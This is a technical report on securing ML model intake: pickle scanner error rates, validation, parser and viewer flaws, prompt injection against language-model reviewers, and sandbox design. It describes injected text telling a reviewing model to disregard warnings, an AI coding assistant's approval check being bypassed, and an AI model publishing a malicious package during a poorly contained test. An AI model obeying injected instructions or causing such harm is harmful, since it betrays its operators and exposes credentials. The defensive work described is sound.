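| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are real, or about 4%. Among the files with a clean verdict, 10 of 97,912 are dangerous, or about one in 9,800. A clean verdict therefore makes a file roughly ten times less likely to be dangerous than it was before the scan. The remaining reassurance comes mostly from dangerous files being rare to begin with.

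The false positive rate largely determines whether people can act on the alarms. If picklescan flags 28.7% of harmless files, as it did in the test by Qin and colleagues, and catches all 100 dangerous ones, then about one alarm in 290 is real. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, about one in eight is real. The Hub's warnings fit this pattern. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a valid scan result, 2,998 were labelled "caution", and the 21 labelled "unsafe" were the false alarms described above. Staff who see such warnings every day will learn to click past them, including any that are real.

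### When the attacker has the same scanner

The rates above apply to attackers who ignore the scanner. But Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling are free, so an attacker can run them on a malicious file first and publish it only if it passes. For a file published this way, the chance of a false negative is 100%, however well the scanner did in tests.

A low miss rate doesn't stop an attacker from getting a malicious file past a scanner, because the attacker can keep trying. If each new version of the file had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 22 versions would pass is about 90%. In a 2025 demonstration, Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on the Hub, and the scanners did not flag it.

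A few such attackers can make a clean verdict less reliable. If 20 of the 100 dangerous files in the example came from people who had first tested them against the scanner, it would miss those 20 and 10% of the other 80. It would then miss 28 files instead of 10, and about one in 3,500 files marked clean would be dangerous. This average can't be used to judge a file that someone made to attack one particular company.

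A clean verdict is therefore reasonable evidence that a model does not contain an old, copied or careless attack, the kinds found in most of the malicious models that researchers have collected. It is weak evidence against a skilled attacker who knows which scanner the target uses and can test the model against it in advance. Such testing helps the attacker much less against a list of permitted functions. The attacker can find out which functions are on the list, but still has to do harm with those functions or find a flaw in the loader.

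### Why a second scanner helps less than expected

Adding a second scanner cuts a 10% miss rate to 1% only if the two scanners' errors are unrelated. Pickle scanners have too much in common for that:

- OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* (2026) describes the same parsing error in picklescan and ModelScan. Picklescan's maintainer fixed it in version 0.0.27.
- ModelScan's release notes, which the security company Safety reproduces, list a change copied from picklescan and contributed by picklescan's own author.
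- According to Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PICKLEFUZZER*, every public pickle scanner they know of relies on Python's pickletools module to read files. An error there can affect all of them at once.
- Cisco found that the same few kinds of unusual file could crash several scanners or make them stop early.

The test by Qin and colleagues also shows how much the failures overlap. Of the 92 malicious models, ModelScan failed to flag 16, picklescan seven and Fickling ten. If these failures had been unrelated, about 0.1 models would be expected to escape all three scanners, but seven did. Qin and colleagues had included those seven because earlier research showed that scanners couldn't read them, so the overlap is larger than it would be in a random sample. Even so, running all three scanners would have caught none of the seven unless the company blocked files whose scans failed.

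Two scanners that each miss 10% of dangerous files would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but they miss 5% if the second misses half of what the first one misses. Their combined false alarm rate is nearly the sum of their separate rates unless they flag the same harmless files. A company gets more from a second check that works differently, such as a restricted loader or a test run in a sandbox, because a file that gets past a scanner's blocklist may still fail that check.

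### Validating a scanner before relying on it

Some industries require formal qualification of tools like these, but a basic validation needs only a few sets of test files, a script that runs the scanner on them, and an isolated machine to run it on.

#### Known-bad and known-good files

The known-bad set consists of malicious models, which the company can take from research collections such as Qin and colleagues'. It should include an example of each of the three causes of false negatives, and models in every storage format the company accepts, because Nice found that some scanners fail only on certain formats. Someone should check the labels, because in a set of 84 files, one wrong label shifts the measured rate by more than a percentage point.

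The known-good set should come from the libraries the company's own staff use. A team using YOLO models will see far more false alarms than a team using text classifiers, and an average from somebody else's sample would not show this difference. For both sets, the record should give the number of files as well as the percentage, and list failed scans separately from clean ones.

#### Malformed and unusual files

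Testing a scanner with known attacks only checks for weaknesses that people already understand. Cisco wrote pickle-fuzzer, which produces thousands of random pickle files per second. The files follow the format's rules closely enough to get past a scanner's first checks but combine instructions in ways that no ordinary program would. Cisco tried the fuzzer on its own scanner first and quickly found files that made the scanner crash or stop before finishing its analysis. Other scanners had similar faults. Fickling's maintainers fixed theirs in version 0.1.5, and picklescan's did so in version 0.0.32.

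Every file should produce either a completed scan or a clear report of failure. Anything else is a fault in the scanner or the script around it, so the tester doesn't need to know whether a random file is dangerous. The set should also include plainly damaged files, such as incomplete downloads and archives with wrong checksums.

#### Comparison with the real loader

In May 2026, Applegate and Kellas published a similarly named tool, PickleFuzzer, that looks for differences between programs that read pickle files. Python includes three such programs. Two load the files, one written in Python and a faster one written in C. The third, pickletools, only lists the instructions in a file.

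PickleFuzzer generates a random but valid pickle file and gives it to all three programs. It records a difference if one program reports an error and another doesn't, or if the two loaders end up with different data in memory. To make this safe and repeatable, it replaces everything the file tries to import with harmless stand-ins.

The tool found 14 differences, all within ten minutes of starting a run. Four affect security, because pickletools stopped with an error on files that at least one loader accepted. Python's developers had fixed three of the four by publication. The fixes are in Python itself, so a company that updates its scanner but keeps an old version of Python may still have the flaws.

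An experienced researcher searched the same programs by hand for 60 hours and also found 14 differences, but only ten were the same. The two searches together found 18. Neither search found every difference, and a test that finds no differences doesn't prove that none exist.

A company can apply the same idea to its own tools by scanning each test file and trying to load it in a sandbox with the exact version of PyTorch its staff use. Any file that PyTorch loads but the scanner can't read needs attention, even if the file is harmless.

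#### A harmless test file before every batch

A scanner that worked last month may not be working today. Its rules may have failed to download, or somebody may have pointed it at an empty folder. Picklescan has options for skipping files by name, and a mistake in one of them could exclude the files that need scanning.

A harmless test file can reveal such faults. It contains a function call that the scanner ought to flag but that would do no damage if someone loaded the file by accident. The company sends the file through the whole process before each batch and continues only if the process blocks it. The picklescan project similarly tests each new release on a public demonstration model, according to its PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*. A blocked test file shows that the scanner is running and that its verdict has an effect. It doesn't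 measure how well the scanner detects real attacks, since nearly any scanner will recognise such an obvious example.

#### Tests after every update

Picklescan changes often. Its release listing on piwheels, *picklescan*, shows 16 versions in 2025 and six more by early March 2026. Each new version can add detections, bring back an old error or start flagging models the company depends on. The company should therefore rerun all its test sets after every update and compare the results file by file, because the total number of detections can stay the same when one appears and another disappears.

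Updates to other software can matter as much. A new version of Python can change how the scanner reads files, a new version of PyTorch can change which files load, and for a scanner like DITTO, a new language model can change every verdict. Any dangerous file that gets past the scanner should go into the known-bad set permanently.

#### Failing closed

To fail closed is to block a file when its scan fails or doesn't finish. Picklescan's exit code is 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. A script that blocks files only when it receives a 1 will let through files whose scans failed. To fail closed, the script should block a file unless it receives a 0, even if it receives no result at all.

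A count of zero infected files may not be enough on its own. Applegate and Kellas show a case where picklescan printed an error message, but its summary still listed zero infected files. The summary also listed zero scanned files, so a script can catch this failure by checking that the scanner examined as many files as it received. The script also needs a time limit, because some scans of the unusual files Cisco uploaded to the Hub stayed in the queue indefinitely.

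JFrog recommends removing a model immediately if its scan fails for any reason. How many harmless models this rule would block depends on the scanner. In the test by Qin and colleagues, picklescan failed on 18 models, so the rule would have blocked seven malicious models and 11 harmless ones. ModelScan failed on 218 models, only nine of them malicious, so the rule would have blocked 209 harmless models, more than a fifth of all the harmless models in the test. Requiring a valid scan result from Hugging Face would exclude about 7% of the pickle files in the researchers' survey of recent repositories.

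Someone has to decide what to do with blocked files, and a long queue creates pressure to approve them without proper review. Before turning blocking on, a company should measure how often its scanner fails on the models it uses. If the rate is high, a scanner that reads more formats will help more than a list of exceptions.

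## How can a file take control of the tool that inspects it?

A file that crashes a scanner has put the program into a state that its developers didn't plan for. From some of these states, a more carefully built file can make the program run commands with all the scanner's permissions.

A file can also take control in ways that don't depend on faulty code. Some tools follow settings that come with the material they inspect. Viewers may treat a label in a model as part of a web page. Converters and tracers have to load the file to do their work, and a language model may interpret text in the file as instructions.

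### Bugs in the code that reads complex formats

A parser is the part of a program that reads a file format. ClamAV, the antivirus program that Hugging Face runs on every file, has parsers for many formats, from PDF to disk images. Much of its code is in C, a language in which programmers have to check for themselves that data fits the memory reserved for it. Suppose a file's header gives the number of entries as ten, and the parser reserves memory for ten. If the file contains twelve and the parser doesn't check, the last two overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The program usually crashes, but if an attacker can control what the extra entries overwrite, it may run the attacker's instructions.

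Cisco's *ClamAV OLE2 File Format Decryption Denial of Service Vulnerability* describes a flaw from January 2025 that could only crash the scanner. A malicious file could do this by making ClamAV read beyond its reserved memory.

In June, ClamAV (2025) announced a more serious flaw, in which a PDF file could make the scanner write outside its memory and might let an attacker run code. Positive Technologies' *CVE-2025-20260* calls code execution possible "although unproven". It also lists versions 1.0.9 and 1.4.3 as affected, but those versions fixed the flaw.

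The PDF flaw affected only scanners set to accept files of at least 1,024 MB and to scan at least 1,025 MB of data. A company that checks models has good reason to raise the limits that far, because the models Qin and colleagues collected range up to 31.7 GB.

ClamAV had four security releases in 2026. The table sorts their 26 catalogued flaws by the effects that ClamAV (2026) describes.

| Release date | Catalogued flaws | Flaws that could overwrite or corrupt memory | Effects of the other flaws |
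|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 1 | 0 | A crash |
| 1 July | 7 | 3 | Crashes, full storage |
| 7 August | 8 | 3 | Crashes, excessive memory use, a file extracted to the wrong folder on Windows |
| 18 November | 10 | 4 | Endless loops, heavy processor use, full storage, reading outside reserved memory |

The flaws in the third column are the most likely to allow code execution. Cisco's category of memory corruption is broader and includes six of the seven July flaws. Cisco reports no evidence that any of the seven allows code execution, although attackers have used similar flaws to execute code on Windows. Memory protections in modern 64-bit systems usually prevent this, but old 32-bit Windows machines are at greater risk. Cisco knew of public code that demonstrated how to exploit two of the August flaws, but knew of no malicious use of either.

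Both of those flaws were in the parser for ZIP archives, the format of many PyTorch files. Most of the other 2026 flaws are in parsers for formats that models don't use, such as Windows installers and help files. A company can keep most of the faulty parsers from running by using a short program to check each file's format before ClamAV opens it and reject files in formats the company doesn't need.

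Crashes also do damage. Cisco warns that on Windows the whole machine may stop responding until someone restarts it. On Linux and Mac only the scanner stops, but unscanned files will get through unless the company's process blocks them when a scan fails. Cisco rates the same flaws as high severity on Windows and medium on the other systems because its Windows product runs the scanner with more privileges. Running a scanner under a restricted account therefore makes any future flaw less serious.

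Cisco offers no workaround for the July and August flaws, so users have to update. A company that pins ClamAV to an exact version had to change that version four times in 2026. Rewriting parsers in a language that checks memory use, such as Rust, would prevent many such bugs but not all. ClamAV now includes some Rust code, and one of the November flaws arose where that code passes log messages to the C code.

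The software that runs models has similar bugs. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Improper Validation of Array Index* (2026) describes a flaw in TensorRT, which runs models quickly on NVIDIA's chips. A malicious ONNX model could run code when someone opened it. ONNX is a safer format than pickle because it describes a model as data, without the instructions that make pickle dangerous, but this doesn't protect against a faulty parser. NVIDIA has issued an update.

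### Tools that follow settings in the material

Many tools that check code read a settings file from the folder they are checking. This is convenient for a team checking its own code, because the settings are kept with the project. It is dangerous when the folder comes from a stranger, because some settings make the tool load more code.

CodeRabbit sells a service that uses AI to review proposed code changes. The service also runs dozens of ordinary static analysis tools, including RuboCop, which checks Ruby programs. As documented, RuboCop runs the code of any extension named in its settings file. But CodeRabbit ran RuboCop with the settings file it found in the submitted code, so anyone who proposed a change could choose what code RuboCop ran.

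*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes a test in which researchers at Kudelski Security proposed a code change containing a RuboCop settings file and an extension. The extension ran on CodeRabbit's production server, where the RuboCop process's environment contained keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, a database login and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app.

The GitHub key gave the widest access. Customers had allowed the app to read and change their code, including in private repositories. Anyone with the key could copy that code, alter it, or replace the programs that a project offers for download. Each access token made with the key expires within ten minutes, but anyone holding the key can make more.

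The figure of one million repositories comes from CodeRabbit's website, not from a count by the researchers. Amiet thinks it probably includes repositories on GitLab and other platforms, which the GitHub key can't open, although the server also held a GitLab token. The researchers showed that the key worked, but they tried it on only a couple of the app's more than 80,000 installations to avoid disrupting the service, so the full extent of the access is an estimate.

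CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) gives the company's account of how it handled the flaw, which the researchers reported on 24 January 2025. CodeRabbit disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three hours, and within 12 hours had moved RuboCop into the sandbox that its other tools already used. Both sides published their accounts on 19 August 2025.

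CodeRabbit says RuboCop was the only tool running outside its sandbox and calls this an oversight. It investigated and found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. The post's heading states that nobody did, but a lack of evidence can't establish that. The post doesn't say when RuboCop began running outside the sandbox, so readers can't tell how long others could have exploited the flaw.

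A sandbox limits what a hostile extension can reach, but RuboCop still runs the extension. To prevent that, the tool has to ignore settings in the submitted material and use a configuration file that the company controls. Projects then can't set their own rules, so a service with many customers may prefer the sandbox. CodeRabbit could also have kept its keys out of RuboCop's environment, since RuboCop doesn't need a database login to check Ruby code.

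A company can test its own scanner for this weakness by adding a settings file to a test repository. The file turns off one harmless rule, and the company checks whether the scan result changes.

### Viewers

People open an unknown model in a viewer because looking at a file seems safer than loading it. One such viewer, Netron, draws a model as a diagram of connected nodes, each representing one step in the model's calculation. Clicking a node opens a sidebar with its details. The interface is a web page, even in the desktop version, which includes its own copy of the Chromium browser.

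The AI security company HiddenLayer found that a model could change that page. According to its *Netron Vulnerability Report* (27 August 2026), Netron inserted text from the model into the sidebar in three places without escaping it. Escaping converts characters that have a special meaning in web pages, so that the browser displays them instead of acting on them. An attacker could put web-page code in a node's name or in the description of an input or output, and the code would take effect when the user clicked on the node.

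Netron also had a policy that blocked scripts inserted this way, but the policy didn't block embedded pages from other websites, which can run their own scripts.

According to HiddenLayer, the model could hide nodes in the diagram, including ones that contain a backdoor, and send requests to other machines on the user's local network. It might also take over the computer, but only if an attacker combined this weakness with one of the known flaws in the older Chromium that shipped with the desktop version. HiddenLayer doesn't report having done this.

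If a company uses Netron to decide which models to accept, the hidden nodes deserve more attention than the possible takeover. A reviewer would see a diagram that the attacker had edited and might approve the model. Comparing the diagram with a plain list of the model's nodes from another program would reveal the hidden ones.

The flaws affected every format Netron supports, and its developer fixed them in version 9.1.3. Most of Netron's code already escaped such text correctly, and the flaws came from three places that didn't. Escaping all text unless a programmer makes an exception would make this mistake less likely.

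### Tools that load the file in order to convert it

Hugging Face runs a public service that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. Users can request a conversion even for a repository they don't own. The service loads the repository's PyTorch file and saves the weights in the new format. An official account, SFconvertbot, then proposes adding the new file to the repository.

HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published on 21 February 2024, reports that a malicious test model ran code on the live conversion service and contacted a server outside Hugging Face. The service loaded each file with PyTorch's ordinary loading function, which at that time ran any instructions in the file. The service's source code showed that its bot's access token was available in the same environment. HiddenLayer did not take the token, but an attacker could have used it to propose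 changes to any repository under the bot's name.

HiddenLayer also concluded that an attacker could alter the service so that it tampered with every model converted afterwards. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers showed only that a change to their imitation of the service survived a page refresh. They didn't try this on the real service.

Repository owners had good reason to trust the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions by then. Google had accepted one for an image model with 3.8 million downloads a month. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with that model. But weights are long lists of numbers, so an owner can't tell from reading a proposed file whether someone has changed them.

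The danger was already known. About a year earlier, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, had reported code execution in the conversion tool. The conversion script also showed a safety warning to people who ran it from the command line.

Hugging Face lists the service as running and has revised the conversion script since HiddenLayer's report. The bot's Hugging Face profile shows the number 51,307. If that number also counts contributions, it suggests that the bot kept working after February 2024. None of this shows that the service now loads files safely. An owner who receives a proposal from the bot can check it by converting the original file separately with a restricted loader and comparing the weights.

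The restricted loader is the most direct fix for any converter. For files it rejects, the company can split the work between a job that loads the file without any keys and a separate job that holds the access token but never loads the file. Using a fresh environment for each conversion would also prevent one model from affecting the next.

### Tools that load the file in order to watch it

Tracing tools load a suspicious file on purpose. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, built a tracer that appears to be the one later studies call ModelTracer. It records the Python functions that run while a model loads. Some libraries contain compiled code that this method can't follow, so the tracer also uses strace, a Linux program that records a process's requests to the operating system. It then searches both records for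 actions such as opening a network connection or starting another program.

If the file is malicious, the attack happens while the tracer is recording. Casey and colleagues therefore ran their tracer, ModelTracer, in a Docker container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. Of the 12,973 models they traced, ModelTracer flagged 86, and the researchers identified 14 of these as malicious. Nine contained code to connect to an outside server and give whoever controlled it a command line on the machine. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison of scanners because it loads the file before analysing it, and they call the tool unsafe to run locally.

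Malicious code may also be able to interfere with the recording. The Python part of the recording runs in the same process as the model's code, so that code could in principle change or stop it. Strace runs outside that process, so its record is harder to alter.

The other 72 alarms, or 84%, were false. Each of those files had opened a connection from the computer to itself and immediately closed it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports that ModelTracer also raised a false alarm on a harmless model because a library the model needed opened a network socket when it started. The tracer in that study loads such libraries before it begins recording, so their activity doesn't count against the model. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) adds that the earlier tracers don't identify which code made a request or follow the model's activity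 into other processes it starts.

DITTO avoids much of this risk because it only simulates the dangerous pickle instructions, but it relies on the real loading library to find them. A bug in that library's parser could therefore give a file control of DITTO as well. Qin and colleagues designed DITTO on the assumption that the library is trustworthy.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model that reviews a file receives its instructions and the file's contents as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore put sentences in the file that the model may follow as if they came from its operator. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

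What an attacker gains depends on the model's permissions. If the model can only return a verdict, injected text can at worst make it report a dangerous file as clean. If the model can also run commands, edit code or use an access key, injected text may make it misuse those permissions.

#### A changed verdict

DITTO's language model can only fill in a fixed form with an explanation and one of two assessments, "likely benign" or "likely malicious". It cannot run commands.

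Qin and colleagues tried one prompt injection on the model. They placed a malicious operation in an otherwise harmless record of more than 800 steps, and added text that presented the operation as routine and instructed the model to disregard warnings. The model identified the operation as an attempt to run a command and described the added text as deceptive.

One failed attempt is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%, by the same calculation used for scanners with perfect scores. The result also applies only to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the language model Qin and colleagues used, and they concede that an attack written for a particular model might work.

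#### A misused permission

CodeRabbit's AI reviewer had permission to change the code, issues and proposed changes in customers' GitHub repositories, according to Amiet. Reading a proposed change and commenting on it requires less access. The Kudelski attack used RuboCop and didn't involve misleading a language model. But if a model could use those permissions itself, injected text might do similar harm without any flaw in RuboCop.

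Some AI tools ask the user to approve risky commands, but this check can also fail. In September 2026, HiddenLayer published two flaws in Mistral Vibe, an AI coding assistant that runs commands on the user's computer. First, an update let the assistant run 31 more commands without approval and didn't restrict which files they could reach, so it could access files anywhere on the computer. Second, the approval check ignored part of each command, which could let an approved program run arbitrary code. HiddenLayer doesn't mention prompt injection in its summaries, but both flaws increase what injected text could do before a person notices.

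The fix is to deny the reviewer access to keys and the ability to run commands. A separate, ordinary program can check that the model's output fits the expected form and then post it as a comment. Injected text can still change the comment, but it can't change the code.

#### The case for AI reviewers

AI reviewers find things that fixed rules miss. Cisco's July 2026 notice credits Trail of Bits, working with the AI company Anthropic, with finding three ClamAV flaws, the oldest of which had been in the code since 2004. It also credits the firm Calif.io, working with Anthropic and its language model Claude, with finding one of the three independently. ClamAV's developers had already received bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests programs with random input. The credits don't show how much of the work the language model did.

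A language model has an advantage in inspecting model files because it can consider how a file uses a function, not only the function's name. For one malicious model, DITTO reduced a record of 258 steps to two, and the language model recognised that the file was running a string of code. Picklescan flagged the two attacks that ModelScan missed only because of an unfamiliar import, whereas DITTO identified the command that the files would run.

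DITTO performs well partly because its ordinary code selects the steps that the language model sees. When Qin and colleagues gave the language model the full record, false alarms rose from seven to 50, and the analysis failed on eight models.

An injection can do more damage to the verdict if the language model may overrule fixed rules. If the model can only add alarms, injected text can stop it from raising one but can't remove an alarm that the fixed rules raised. However, the company also keeps all the false alarms from those rules. DITTO raises far fewer false alarms because its language model may clear suspicious operations, but an attacker would try to influence exactly that decision. A company that wants fewer false alarms can have a person check the operations in any file that the model clears after a fixed rule has flagged it. DITTO's ordinary code lists the operations, so that person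 doesn't have to rely on the language model's explanation.

The table below lists the tools by type and gives the worst result for each, marking whether anyone has demonstrated it.

| Tool type | What the file can influence | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus scanner (ClamAV) | The parser's memory, processor time and storage | Code execution, possible but unproven; crashes are the usual result |
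| Software that runs models (TensorRT) | The parser's memory | Code execution with the program's permissions, reported by Zero Day Initiative |
| Code checker that reads settings from the material (RuboCop at CodeRabbit) | Which extra code the tool loads | Code execution and theft of keys to customers' repositories, demonstrated |
| Viewer (Netron) | What the page displays and which addresses it contacts | Takeover of the computer, possible only with a second flaw |
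| Converter with an unrestricted loader (Hugging Face's service in 2024) | Anything the conversion process can reach | Code execution, demonstrated; theft of the bot's token, possible |
| Tracer (ModelTracer) | Anything the container allows, and possibly part of the recording | Code execution on every malicious file, by design; the container has to limit the damage |
| Language model that only gives a verdict (DITTO) | The verdict and its explanation | A dangerous file reported as clean, possible; the one attempt failed |
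| Language model that can run commands (Mistral Vibe) | Which commands the model runs | File access or code execution without the user's approval, possible |

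## How should an analysis environment be isolated?

Nobody can rule out that a file will take control of a scanner, so a company has to decide beforehand what a hijacked scanner could reach. On an ordinary CI runner, five things need protecting:

- credentials, such as the cloud keys and publishing passwords that the malicious Trivy releases stole
- the internal network, where other machines may accept connections from the runner without a password
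- other files under test, because a hijacked scanner could copy a confidential model or alter one that has already passed
- the scanner's own program and rules, because an attacker who edits them can affect every later scan
- the report, which determines whether the file goes through

In 2026, a security company lost credentials through a scanner that routinely installed new Python packages to check them for malware. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one of those packages was malicious, and an AI model had published it during a badly contained test. The package's code ran on the scanner and sent away credentials that gave access to more of the company's systems. Keeping credentials off the scanner would have prevented the theft.

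### Five kinds of environment

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and devices. Programs use these through system calls, such as a request to open a file. Flaws in how the kernel handles these calls are the most common route for attacks on the host, according to gVisor's *Security Model*. Sandboxes therefore differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a program can reach.

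A restricted process is an ordinary program with some system calls blocked and some files hidden. The host's kernel still handles the remaining calls, and a flaw in any of them can expose the host. The list of permitted calls also has to closely match the calls the program needs, which is harder for a scanner that reads many formats than for one that reads only pickle.

A container, such as one run by Docker, adds a separate view of the files, processes and network. It still uses the host's kernel.

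gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs in user space, which means that the host treats it as an ordinary program without special privileges. It answers the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own calls to the host.

Amazon's Firecracker runs each job in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own Linux kernel. The processor separates the virtual machine's memory from the host's, and software called a hypervisor manages the boundary.

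A separate physical machine shares neither a kernel nor a processor with the company's other systems.

| Environment | Shared with the host | What has to fail for code to get out | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Kernel, processor, visible files | A permitted system call, or a rule that allows too much | Little added delay |
| Container (Docker) | Kernel, processor, any connected folders | The kernel, the program that starts containers, or a careless setting | Starts in 0.57 seconds, then runs at nearly full speed |
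| gVisor | Processor, and the kernel through gVisor's own calls | gVisor's kernel and then the host's | Starts in 0.68 seconds, with slower memory access |
| Firecracker | Processor and hypervisor software | The hypervisor software or the processor | Starts in 2.4 seconds, with slower memory access |
| Separate machine | Only the network or storage media that connect it | An open network path, infected media, or altered firmware that survives a wipe | No slowdown, but the company pays for hardware and reinstallation |

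The start-up times come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing sandbox called Edera, so its researchers had an interest in showing the others as slow. In the study's processor test, Firecracker handled only 183.8 events per second, against 366.7 for Kata Containers, which also puts each container in a virtual machine. Since both use the same hardware feature, the gap probably reflects how the researchers configured them more than the overhead of virtual machines.

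*Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which ordinary containers ran at nearly full speed, with most of the overhead coming from heavy reading and writing. It also cites work in which the kernel's own isolation features added little delay. A scanner spends much of its time reading large files, so a company should time a few real scans instead of relying on processor tests.

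Speed also depends on what else the host is running. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a memory-heavy program for 80 minutes and added a competing program every ten minutes, up to seven. As the competing programs started, the memory-heavy program slowed down in an ordinary container and in gVisor. In Firecracker it was slower after starting, but the competing programs didn't affect it. A company that scans many models at once on one host may therefore lose less speed with virtual machines than their start-up times suggest.

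#### Escapes by class

An escape is a flaw that lets code inside a sandbox run on the host. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* ranks it as the most severe kind of issue. Escapes fall into classes that match the table's third column.

Flaws in the host's kernel threaten restricted processes and containers most directly. gVisor's developers give the example of Dirty Cow, a 2016 flaw that let a program use precise timing to take control of system memory. A program in gVisor can't directly make the calls to the host's kernel that this attack requires.

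Other flaws are in the software that sets up containers. In November 2025, the maintainers of runc, the program that starts containers for Docker, fixed three flaws that could let a malicious container write to sensitive parts of the host. In July 2025, NVIDIA fixed a flaw in the toolkit that gives containers access to its graphics chips. The flaw could let a container image run code on the host. Static scanning needs no graphics chip, so a scanning environment can leave that toolkit out. gVisor replaces runc, but its developers warn that a flaw elsewhere in the launching software could cause a container to start without gVisor.

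Hypervisors have flaws too. In March 2025, Broadcom fixed flaws in VMware's hypervisor that attackers had apparently used to escape from a virtual machine to its host. This is evidence that such escapes happen, but not of how often they would happen with Firecracker, which emulates far fewer devices.

Some processor flaws let one program read another's data without running any code on the host. gVisor and virtual machines offer little protection against these flaws, which is a reason to keep secrets off any host that scans untrusted files.

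Researchers and developers disagree about whether gVisor or a virtual machine isolates better. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) and *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) both rank gVisor lower because it relies on the host's kernel for some operations. gVisor's developers answer that a virtual machine's supporting software also relies on the host, and often runs there without restrictions. But in their own introduction, they call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation. Both options isolate much better than an ordinary container. The choice may depend on compatibility, since gVisor doesn't support every system call and some programs won't run in it.

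### Scanning a 15 GB model file

Suppose a company wants to scan a 15 GB PyTorch file. It can divide the work so that no environment both opens the file and holds anything worth stealing:

1. A fetch job downloads the file. It can contact only the Hub and a storage area for unchecked files, and it holds a read-only access token if the repository requires one. The job computes the file's digest but never opens the file as a model. At one gigabit per second, the download takes two minutes.
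2. The host starts a new Firecracker virtual machine from a read-only image that contains the scanner and its rules. The virtual machine has no credentials and no network device. The host attaches the model file as a read-only disk.
3. The scanner reads the file and sends a short report to the host through a single channel.
4. The host shuts down the virtual machine and deletes its temporary disk, whatever the result. A file that hijacked the scanner therefore can't affect the next scan.

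Leaving out the network device is safer than adding a firewall rule that blocks traffic, because someone can later change the rule by mistake.

The host enforces limits on each scan, since a hijacked scanner could ignore its own. These values are illustrative:

| Limit | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 GB | The scanner can read the weights in pieces, so it doesn't need to hold all 15 GB |
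| Time | 15 minutes | Reading 15 GB at 250 MB per second takes one minute, which leaves ample time for analysis |
| Unpacked size | 20 GB | PyTorch normally stores weights uncompressed, so an honest file unpacks to about 15 GB |
| Report size | 1 MB | A verdict and a list of findings need very little space |

The host sets a fixed amount of memory when it starts the virtual machine, and a 20 GB temporary disk caps the file's unpacked size. If a scan reaches any limit without finishing, the company blocks the file. The company should set the limits by first scanning its known-good models, because a limit that is too low would block harmless files.

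Firecracker took about 1.9 seconds longer to start than Docker in the Edera study, which adds around 3% to a one-minute scan. Even if Firecracker also halved the processor speed, the scan would take about two minutes. Some rented cloud machines can't run virtual machines, but gVisor's default mode works on them because it needs no hardware support for virtualisation.

#### Reading the report

The file may have taken control of the program that wrote the report, so the company has to treat the report as untrusted input. A small program on the host can accept only reports in a fixed format, with a verdict from a short list, the number of files scanned, and a limited number of findings. If a report doesn't fit that format, the program rejects it and blocks the model.

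The host, rather than the scanner, should record any facts it already has, including the model file's digest, the scanner image's digest and the time of the scan. If the scanner supplied these, a hijacked scanner could attach a clean verdict to a different file.

Findings often include text copied from the model, such as function names. If staff read the findings on a web page, the page has to escape that text, which Netron failed to do. A language model that summarises the findings needs the same restrictions as any other AI reviewer.

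The host should also never mount a disk that the virtual machine has written to. Doing so would make the host's kernel interpret a file system that an attacker may have built, and gVisor's threat model does not cover that kind of attack.

#### Getting new rules to a scanner without a network

An update job with network access downloads new versions of the scanner and its rules but never handles model files. It checks the signatures or digests of the downloads, runs the new scanner on the company's test files and builds a new read-only image. The host then starts its virtual machines from that image, which it identifies by digest. If a new version performs badly, the company can return to the previous image.

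The rules are then only as recent as the last successful update. A nightly job keeps them about a day old at most, but if it fails unnoticed, the scanner will keep using old rules and reporting clean verdicts. The host can prevent this by refusing to scan when the rules are more than, say, seven days old. It should use the date recorded by the update job rather than the image's build date, because an image built today can contain rules from last month.

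Somebody has to carry the image to a separate physical machine with no network connection on storage media. The machine should verify the image before installing it, and the media should be wiped before going back to an ordinary computer.

Some scanners send their findings to an outside service, such as a hosted language model. The company can split such a scanner into two jobs. The first reads the model file offline and records the findings, and the second sends that record to the service without opening the file. This also lets the company limit what leaves its premises, which matters if the model is confidential.

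### Three attacks on this design

A malicious scanner could pass the update job's checks, as Trivy v0.69.4 probably would have. It would find no keys in the virtual machine and have no connection for sending data out, but every new virtual machine would include it because it is part of the image. It could read each model the company scans and report any file its author chooses as clean, while still flagging all the company's test files correctly. It could also hide a little information in the findings for someone who can read the reports, although the fixed form of the findings leaves less room for this.

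A file that exploits a parser flaw to hijack a trustworthy scanner controls only one scan. It can forge a clean verdict, use up the 15 minutes allotted or try to escape the virtual machine. Escaping would require a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the processor. The file can't change the stored copy of the model or the scanner's rules, because both are read-only, and it can't reach other models, because the host attached only one.

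If the scanner misses code that runs when a model is loaded, that code can run during conversion or testing without the attacker needing a parser flaw. Those jobs therefore need the same kind of environment as scanning, with a new virtual machine for each model and no network access or credentials.

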